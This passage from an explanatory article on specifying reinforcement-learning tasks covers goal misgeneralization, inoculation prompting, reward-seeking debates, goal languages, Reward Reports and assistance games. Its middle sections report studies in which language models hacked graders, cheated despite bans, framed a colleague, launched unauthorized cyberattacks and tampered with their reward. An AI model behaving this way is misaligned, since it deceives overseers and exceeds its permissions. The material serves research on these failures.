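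These are early results, mostly from small networks trained on games. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. But the problem also occurs outside games and reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, in which the model first asked the user for the missing values. When the model then had to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?"

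### Testing on too few situations

A set of tests can also leave a task undetermined. "Control the traffic lights at an intersection" sounds like one task, but intersections differ in their lanes, turns and traffic. Researchers often evaluate a method at only a few of them. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested six methods on 164 intersections based on Salt Lake City, Utah. They scored each method by the average delay per vehicle, relative to an untuned fixed timer, so lower scores are better. A method's overall score is

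$$E = \sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

where sᵢ is its score at intersection i and pᵢ is the share of intersections that are of that kind.

A learning method called IPPO scored 0.84 at the single intersection used for comparison but 1.7 over the whole family, the worst of the six methods. Two conventional methods, one of them a tuned fixed timer, did better over the family than all four learning methods. Reversals like this are easy to produce. For example, a method that scores 0.84 at 10% of intersections and 1.8 at the rest has an overall score of about 1.7.

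The CoinRun agents had to apply what they had learned to new levels. Here, the researchers trained each learning method afresh at every intersection, so what failed to generalize was the conclusion about which method was best. They found the same thing in a standard exercise, balancing a pole on a cart, where four algorithms had perfect scores on the usual version but different scores across 576 versions.

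Jayawardana and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence against using reinforcement learning for traffic lights. They also propose reducing the number of tests by grouping similar intersections and testing one from each group. This gave reasonably accurate estimates when the number of tests was half the size of the family.

Alice's task is incomplete until she decides which situations belong to the family and how much weight each gets. Jayawardana and colleagues weighted intersections by how common they were, but a city that cares most about its busiest intersections might use different weights and get a different ranking.

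Developers of language models have a similar problem, with far more situations to consider. In its 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning of such severe misalignment from its pre-release audits. It has since added tests, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope. If every exercise in a test has an allowed solution, a model that always stays within its limits can look the same as one that exceeds them when it gets stuck.

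### Instructions that change the lesson

Alice can also influence what Bob learns by changing the instructions that accompany his training. Suppose she has to train a language model on programming answers that cheat. The answers are consistent with both "always cheat" and "cheat when asked". If the instructions explicitly ask for cheating, the model is more likely to learn "cheat when asked", and it may behave well when nobody asks it to cheat. Two papers published in October 2025 call this technique inoculation prompting.

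Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B, a small language model, on Python solutions that passed one visible test by hard-coding the answer. They added instructions to the training prompts, such as a request for code that works only on that test. When evaluated without these instructions, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary instructions. With two of the four wordings, it solved more problems than it had before training, although every solution in its training data was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well.

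Inoculation also worked in three other settings, where the unwanted behavior was agreeing with a user's wrong answers, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, or writing toxic replies. The instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behavior before training tended to inoculate best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the Qwen model did not cheat before training under any of the instructions, so this way of choosing a wording failed. In the test of agreement with wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

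In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in GPT-4.1, a much larger model. They trained it on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they instructed it to speak Spanish during training, it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

Tan and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect for three datasets, one of which contained only unusual tastes in art, music and literature. They suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. A similar instruction that didn't mention the fault did not produce this reduction.

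The models in both papers learned from fixed answers, not rewards, so the papers provide only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. But rewards have the same limitation as fixed answers, since both identify an output as good without giving the reason.

Later work has found several limits:

- The unwanted behavior can return when a prompt resembles the training instructions. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a version of the technique built around an invented token. On prompts similar to the training data, the misalignment score was 0.21 with the usual instructions and 0.51 with an instruction that mentioned quarantine. Even a negated version of the training instruction often brought the behavior back.
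- Some instructions are too weak. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behavior before training, possibly because the models refused harmful requests.
- Inoculating every example may suppress useful traits as well. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) therefore gives the inoculating instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get neutral, unrelated or opposite instructions.

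### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study in which models learned to hack the rewards in the company's own programming environments and then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not repeat it exactly because they had neither the models nor the training system.

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI published a reproduction with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, on difficult programming problems. The grader had three known loopholes, including one that let a program exit before the tests ran. In one version of the experiment, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the model was trained on roughly 70,000 invented documents about the loopholes before reinforcement learning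 began.

When the instructions described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat despite the ban. After reading the documents instead, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

The effect on other behavior varied widely. One 7-billion-parameter model that had read the documents framed a colleague in 65% of runs of a test for framing, but it was misaligned in only 2.5% to 5.5% of cases on three other tests. When the training was repeated, the framing rate was 39%. The control model, trained the same way but without the loopholes, also became slightly more misaligned, so the effect of cheating is harder to isolate. The evidence was clearer for the 32-billion-parameter model.

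Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation during reinforcement learning, which comes closer to holding the reward fixed and changing only the wording. They trained one small model six times with different instructions, from forbidding the cheat to requesting it. The model learned to cheat every time, and did so fastest when asked to. On two tests, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts, and they describe their results as less clear than Anthropic's. One run for each wording is too few to tell whether inoculation works in this setting.

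They suggest several reasons why misalignment spread only weakly. Their models may have memorized three simple tricks without learning a general tendency to cheat, or may not have associated cheating with bad character as strongly as Claude does. If so, models that start with different associations can learn different things from the same reward.

Anthropic's *training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a larger experiment from 2026, in which the company trained a model the size of its Opus models on 80 environments it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks and tampered with its reward. But it appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and no harmful way to earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current run. Its behavior looks more like a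 learned pursuit of high scores than a general tendency to do harm.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Researchers disagree about whether training produces learners that pursue reward for its own sake. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that it generally doesn't. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would rather get the reward than eat the pizza.

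The argument concerns algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly. In its simplest form, REINFORCE changes the network's weights θ after an action according to

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where G is the return that followed the action and α sets the size of the change. A high return makes the action more likely in similar states. The return determines how the weights change, but nothing in the rule requires the network to represent reward or aim for it. In CoinRun, the algorithm strengthened whatever had led to the coin, which turned out to be going right.

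Critics object that this covers only some learners. A program that predicts the results of its actions and searches for the plan with the highest reward does pursue reward, because its designers built it to. They also expect highly capable agents to plan this way. Part of the disagreement is about words, since an algorithm can search for policies with high reward and still produce a policy that pursues something else.

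Reward hacking by language models doesn't settle the question either. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test may have learned the goal of making tests pass rather than the goal of getting the reward that follows. An experiment to distinguish these goals would have to use a situation where passing the tests and receiving the reward require different actions.

Newer evidence gives the critics more support. OpenAI reports that, without special prompting, versions of several leading models saved during training reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. It considers this evidence of reward-seeking but a poor way to measure it, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. A model might also seek a grader's approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking does not distinguish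 this from valuing approval for its own sake.

The model that Anthropic trained on hackable environments comes closer to Turner's reward optimizer, since it tampered with its reward. But Anthropic chose those environments because they could be hacked, so the result shows that such training can produce this behavior without showing that ordinary training usually does.

The two views imply different priorities for Alice. If Bob pursues reward, she has to close every loophole and keep him from tampering with the grader. She also has to test him both with and without a visible grader, because good behavior in one case may not carry over to the other.

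If Bob does not pursue reward, the reward function is only part of what determines his goal. Alice also has to choose the training situations, the instructions and the model she starts from, since changing any of these can change what Bob learns from the same reward. Reward functions that rank all policies identically may still lead him to different goals. Potential-based shaping, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged but can reinforce different actions early in training, and a learner that never reaches the best policy may keep the habits it formed then.

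## What a rigorous task specification would contain

Training situations, instructions and the starting model all affect what Bob learns, so a reward function is only part of what Alice has to write down. Failures that designers have already run into suggest eight items:

| Item | A failure that can follow without it |
|---|---|
| The learner's observations and actions | The reward depends on something Bob cannot see, such as the song he played in the last room |
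| The class of environments | CoinRun agents run past the coin, because it was always at the end of the level in training |
| A preference over behaviors, including bad ones | A penalty for every step makes walking into the fire better than standing still |
| A language with a stated meaning | People include "holding the suitcase" in a goal that describes only the final state |
| Time and endings | A taxi keeps re-entering the pickup square to cut off later penalties |
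| A task metric separate from the training signals | A bicycle collects rewards for progress while riding in circles |
| What is deliberately left open | A robot drives into lava that its designer never thought of |
| Tests of the specification | Seven of nine driving rewards rank a crash above staying parked |

### A specification for clearing a table

Rewards work best when a single unit, such as time, money or energy, covers every outcome. Littman and colleagues show why rewards are hard to write with the example of a one-armed household robot that clears the table after dinner. The robot might drop a clean fork or scuff a wall on the way to the dishwasher, and few people could name a meaningful price for a scuff.

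Alice starts with what Bob can observe and do. He receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the force on its gripper. He can drive, grasp, put things down, ask a question and stop. These limits affect what she can ask for. If Bob can't see whether a mug is full, "don't spill anything" requires a rule that treats every mug as full.

She then describes the homes the task covers. Each has one dining table, a dishwasher on the same floor, and people or pets who may walk in at any time. She weights each kind of home by how common it is. The training homes also have to vary enough to distinguish the intended task from others. If the dishwasher is always to the left of the table, "load the dishwasher" and "carry the dishes left" earn the same reward. Tables with lit candles are outside the task, so Bob should stop if he sees such a table.

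Next comes the preference. Alice doesn't need a price for either accident, because she can compare risks instead. Suppose she would rather have a fork dropped at every dinner than a wall scuffed at one dinner in 20. But she would accept a scuff at one dinner in 50 to avoid all those dropped forks. If f is the cost of a dropped fork and w the cost of a scuff, then

$$\frac{w}{50} < f < \frac{w}{20}$$

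so a scuff is as bad as somewhere between 20 and 50 dropped forks. She settles on 30. Similar questions put the value of a cleared table at 15 forks. Before counting time, clearing the table without damage is worth 15, clearing it and dropping a fork 14, leaving it alone 0, and clearing it but scuffing a wall −15. Bob should therefore leave the dishes if he is more likely than not to scuff a wall.

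Alice won't trade injuries for clean tables. But giving strict priority to avoiding injury could keep the robot from ever moving, since any movement carries some risk. So she sets a limit instead, allowing the arm to press on a person with more than a certain force at no more than one dinner in 1,000.

Her specification now uses two languages, so she has to state what each means and how they combine. The limit consists of a temporal formula that is true or false of each run and a required probability that it is true. The rest of the specification is an undiscounted sum of rewards, averaged over possible runs. Among policies that respect the limit, the one with the highest average sum is best. Any policy that breaks the limit is worse than all of these, and it is worse the more often its runs violate the formula.

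A run starts when someone asks Bob to clear the table. It ends when he reports that he has finished, when someone tells him to stop, or after 40 minutes. Each minute carries a penalty of 0.1. Alice also has to decide how long the result must last. Thórisson and colleagues point out that a physical goal state always has to hold at least long enough for someone to detect it. A plate balanced on the edge of the counter is off the table for a moment before it falls, so Alice requires everything to stay in place for a minute after the run ends.

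Training may need more frequent feedback than this. If Alice rewards Bob for each dish that leaves the table, he could earn more by putting dishes back and removing them again. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a similar example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Alice can use potential-based shaping to avoid this, but she still judges Bob by a separate metric. An inspector scores him on 3,000 dinners in homes he has never seen. If he never exceeds the force limit at those dinners, she can be about 95% confident that he would exceed it at fewer than one dinner in 1,000.

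The specification has to distinguish what Alice leaves open because she doesn't care, such as the order in which Bob takes the dishes, from what she leaves open because she hasn't decided, such as whether to keep the leftovers. If Bob treats an undecided question as one that doesn't matter, he may throw away food she would have wanted the next day. Alice's default for undecided questions is that Bob leaves the item where it is and asks her.

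Finally, Alice tests the specification on imagined runs before any training. Suppose she has defined "cleared" as "nothing is on the table". Loading the dishwasher takes 10 minutes and returns 15 − 1 = 14. Tipping everything into the trash takes 2 minutes and returns 15 − 0.2 = 14.8. Alice prefers the first run, so she has to specify where the dishes should end up. She would find a second gap if she imagined Bob clearing the plates while people are still eating.

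### Rewards as form, preferences as meaning

Abel and Ho's argument implies that a specification's language must have a stated meaning. They start from the premise that goals guide rational behavior and can be combined. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury has a combined goal, which calls for a more gradual training plan.

Behaviors don't combine in the same way. In Abel and Ho's example, one goal is for a rat to get a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and another is to get the big piece and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route, and averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. Combining the goals before choosing a route gives one that collects all three pieces.

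Linguists separate the form of a sentence (its syntax) from its meaning (its semantics). "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but describe the same event. Abel and Ho apply this distinction to goals in reinforcement learning, comparing rewards to words and value to a sentence built from them. They treat both as part of a goal's form, and a preference over policies as its meaning.

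Two sets of rules connect the rewards to the preference. Syntactic rules determine how rewards combine into a value, both over time and over chance outcomes. Semantic rules determine what preference a set of values represents. Without these rules, a list of rewards has no definite meaning. For example, under simple addition, the rewards 2, −1, 0, 4 (an example from Abel and Ho) are better than 3, 0, 0, 0, because they total 5 rather than 3. A discount factor of 0.5 reverses the order, because the totals become 2 and 3.

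The distinction also explains when a change to a reward is harmless. Potential-based shaping is harmless because it changes a goal's form but keeps its meaning. In Abel and Ho's counterpart to the circling bicycle, a runner gets credit for beating the previous day's time but no penalty for getting slower. This reward changes the goal's meaning, because the runner does best by alternating slow and fast days.

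Goals with similar meanings can differ in usefulness. "Cook at home more" means roughly the same as "eat out less", but it is easier to plan from, because a person can start with a single dish instead of a long list of restaurants to avoid.

Abel and Ho compare goal languages by what they can express and how convenient they are to compute with. Convenience here mainly means support for dynamic programming. These are most of the languages in their table:

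| Goal language | How it judges behavior | Supports dynamic programming | Expresses more than Markov reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum | Yes | – |
| Distributional | Keeps track of the whole spread of returns | Yes | No |
| First-order logic | Whether certain facts become true | Yes | No |
| Average reward | Reward per step over an endless run | Yes | Yes |
| Risk-sensitive | Return, adjusted for risk | Yes | Yes |
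| Blackwell optimality | Best for every discount close enough to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Temporal logic | Whether events happen in the right order | Yes | Yes |
| Lexicographic | Strict priorities among objectives | No | Yes |
| Satisficing | Whether the result is good enough | Unknown | Yes |
| Reward programs | Code that calculates rewards | Varies | Yes |

The table also lists constraints, such as Alice's force limit, among the languages that express more than Markov reward. But it compares each language only with Markov reward, so a designer can't tell from it whether temporal logic covers everything that average reward does. A designer can settle more such questions with the comparison of 17 formalisms, which treats a specification as a ranking of policies. Abel and Ho's contribution is to show expressiveness alongside computational convenience, which is useful because Alice has to trade one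 against the other.

Abel and Ho leave open which axioms should connect the form of a goal to its meaning. Bowling and colleagues' five axioms are one answer, for discounted sums of Markov rewards. Abel and Ho ask what other sets are possible, and whether a choice about how rewards combine forces a choice about what the rewards mean. They also ask where a theory should begin. Starting from rewards makes calculation easy, perhaps because researchers chose the rules for that purpose. A theory that starts from preferences, as Alice did with her forks, must account for how long a preference takes to describe and how hard it is to compute with. Finally, they ask how the same trade-offs shape goals in human and animal minds.

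Abel and Ho suspect, but don't prove, that every account of goals tied to experience will reduce to a preference of some kind. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues had described preferences as just one more language for goals and expected there to be others. If there are others, a preference may also leave out part of what Alice means.

### Earlier attempts at parts of the list

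Existing definitions of a task cover some of the eight items. The usual definition, given in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, consists of an environment and a reward. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) adds what the agent observes, a starting state and a goal. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) pairs an environment with a score for the complete history of a run, and lets the task include a time limit. This score can depend on the order of events, which a Markov reward can do only with extra memory. White's formalism covers time and endings more thoroughly, and the task theory that Thórisson and colleagues called for in 2016 would include deadlines and energy budgets.

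Software interfaces also require developers to specify parts of a task. According to *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most developers follow OpenAI Gym's interface, which makes them define the observations, a way to reset the environment, and code that in effect contains the transitions and rewards. The owner of a table-clearing robot would struggle to write this if they couldn't program. The agenda therefore calls for benchmarks whose environments have descriptions in natural language or in small special-purpose languages.

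A more ambitious attempt uses one formal object for several items. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, write a task as a tree of subtasks with rules about their order. They use the tree to derive frequent rewards, a curriculum that introduces the task in stages, and a diagnosis of what the trained policy does. They tested the method on six specifications. Using one tree avoids errors in translating between separate objects, but it makes the task metric less independent of the reward. If Alice's tree defines "cleared" as an empty table, a policy that puts the dishes in the trash will earn the reward and pass the diagnosis. She would still need an inspector who doesn't work from the tree.

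### Reward Reports

Some researchers have approached the problem as one of documentation. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a questionnaire that designers fill in and keep updating after a system is in use. It has six sections:

- System details: who runs the system, and since when.
- Optimization intent: the goal, the measures of success and known ways of failing.
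- Institutional interface: who is affected, and how they can contest a decision.
- Implementation: the reward, environment, algorithm and data, including how the designers scaled the parts of the reward.
- Evaluation: the tests before release, and how far their results apply afterwards.
- System maintenance: when to review the report, what should trigger an early review, and a log of changes.

The questionnaire separates performance metrics, which are in the reward or guide its tuning, from oversight metrics, which designers only monitor. It asks why each oversight metric is not part of the reward. For the table-clearing robot, an oversight metric might be how often people step out of its way.

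Gilbert and colleagues wrote an example with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. The example included questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public operation.

These questions go beyond the eight items. Gilbert and colleagues warn that a deployed system can change the setting it was designed for. Their example is Los Gatos, California, where routing software sent drivers through suburban streets and caused congestion. Similarly, a family with a table-clearing robot might start leaving tools and letters among the dishes. Alice should therefore state in her specification when she will revise it and whether others who eat at the table have a say.

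However, a Reward Report does not have to define a preference formally or rank bad behaviors. The designers of a driving reward could answer every question in the report and still publish a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked. The reports would complement formal tests but can't replace them.

A companion policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), describes the long-term aim as certifying systems in particular fields, and suggests that the US government's voluntary AI risk framework could refer to the reports. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) uses the reports as an example of documentation that follows a system after its release. Like the original proposal, it applies the language of reinforcement learning to systems built in other ways that use data from their surroundings.

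### Can anyone write down everything they want?

Lawyers and economists have studied this question for decades, because no contract covers everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably don't intend it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

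Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for many of the same reasons contracts are. Designers can't think of every situation, and covering the ones they can think of takes time. Some things that matter are impossible to measure or describe clearly. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Better drafting therefore reduces the gaps but can't eliminate them.

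People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. Suppose a worker hired to carry boxes across a room finds a vase in the way. The worker will walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes gets no reward for avoiding the vase. A general rule against disturbing things wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the circumstances. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, unless the patients consider the vase sacred.

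This is a strong argument against claiming that any specification is complete, but the eight items don't require completeness. Alice can leave behaviors unranked, list the questions she hasn't settled and say who will answer them. Contracts can similarly provide for renegotiation or for a judge to fill the gaps. Gaps that Alice doesn't know about are harder to handle, because her default, that Bob should leave things alone and ask, helps only if he recognizes that a situation is unusual.

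Contract theory gives another reason to keep the metric separate from the training reward. Economists have shown that when one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, a strong reward for the measurable part can draw effort away from the rest. A school may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than by test scores. If Alice can measure Bob's speed accurately but his care only roughly, the best training reward may give speed less weight than she does.

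### Does a task depend on the agent?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether something counts as an agent depends on choices an observer makes, including where to draw its boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, one can draw a learner's boundary around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers. The paper cites a proof that the optimal policy can change with this choice. If so, a task can't be defined for an environment alone.

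Some problems are defined in terms of agents. For example, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* defines continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning.

The objection is correct, and it explains why observations and actions come first on the list. Thórisson and colleagues already proposed including an agent's body in the task and leaving out its mind. Alice can make her specification less sensitive to the boundary by ranking events in the kitchen instead of motor commands. Bob might control the force in each joint, or choose actions such as "grasp the fork" and leave the details to existing software. These choices give him different policies, but a dropped fork is equally bad under both.

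An agent that never stops learning has no finished policy to score, so it needs a different metric. Alice could score everything Bob does over his first year, including the mistakes he makes while learning. She would then have to specify how much an early mistake matters compared with a later one.

### Learning the objective through interaction

Perhaps Alice shouldn't write down her preference at all. Inverse reward design treats her written reward as evidence of what she wants, and Bob could learn from her other actions too. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also called an assistance game, Alice and Bob act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that only Alice knows. Bob starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as he watches her.

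Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that Bob should learn to satisfy Alice's wishes rather than simply copy them. If he sees that she wants coffee in the morning, he should learn to bring her coffee, not to want it himself. The shared reward also gives Alice a reason to teach Bob. In one of their examples, Alice can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. Bob can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and Bob initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

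Suppose θ is 0.52. If Alice does what is best for her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. Bob concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If Alice instead makes one of each, she earns only 1. But if Bob takes this to mean that she values both about equally, he makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The total rises from 47.84 to 51. An algorithm that assumes Alice always acts as if she were alone would miss this signal.

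For years, researchers could solve only small games of this kind. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation exponentially and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, then trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

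In tests with a simulated human, the assistant reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This is good evidence that Bob can learn details that Alice never wrote down.

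*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a human and an assistant interact over many rounds. The human's preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does. The paper gives efficient algorithms whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed policies would earn. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

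All these methods still start from a partial specification. Alice or another designer must supply the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount and a family of possible rewards. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows the usual assumption that both players also know the starting probabilities. If every reward in the family ignores scuffed walls, Bob can watch Alice steer carefully around corners for years without learning that she cares about the walls, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

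| Item | What interaction can supply | What the designer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and actions | – | What each player can see and do |
| Environments | Experience of Alice's own home | The range of homes to prepare for |
| Preference | Which possible reward fits Alice best | The possible rewards and their starting probabilities |
| Language | Signals that both players come to understand | How rewards combine, and how Alice's actions reflect her wishes |
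| Time and endings | – | The discount and the length of the game |
| Task metric | Alice's reactions | A check that doesn't rely on Bob's guess about her wishes |
| What is left open | Answers as new cases come up | What Bob may do while he is unsure |
| Tests | Corrections that expose a wrong guess | Trials with real people |

The model of how Alice's actions reflect her wishes is a new source of error. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studied people who are still discovering what they like. An assistant that assumed they already knew could leave them worse off than having no assistant. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids guessing the reward by having the assistant increase the person's empowerment, roughly their influence over what happens next. But the designers still choose that objective, and a robot that increases Alice's options may not clear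 her table.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about which reward function Alice has, but not about whether she has one. She may have no view on how many dropped forks are as bad as one scuff until Bob asks. Her answer then creates the preference, but Bob treats it as evidence of one she already had.
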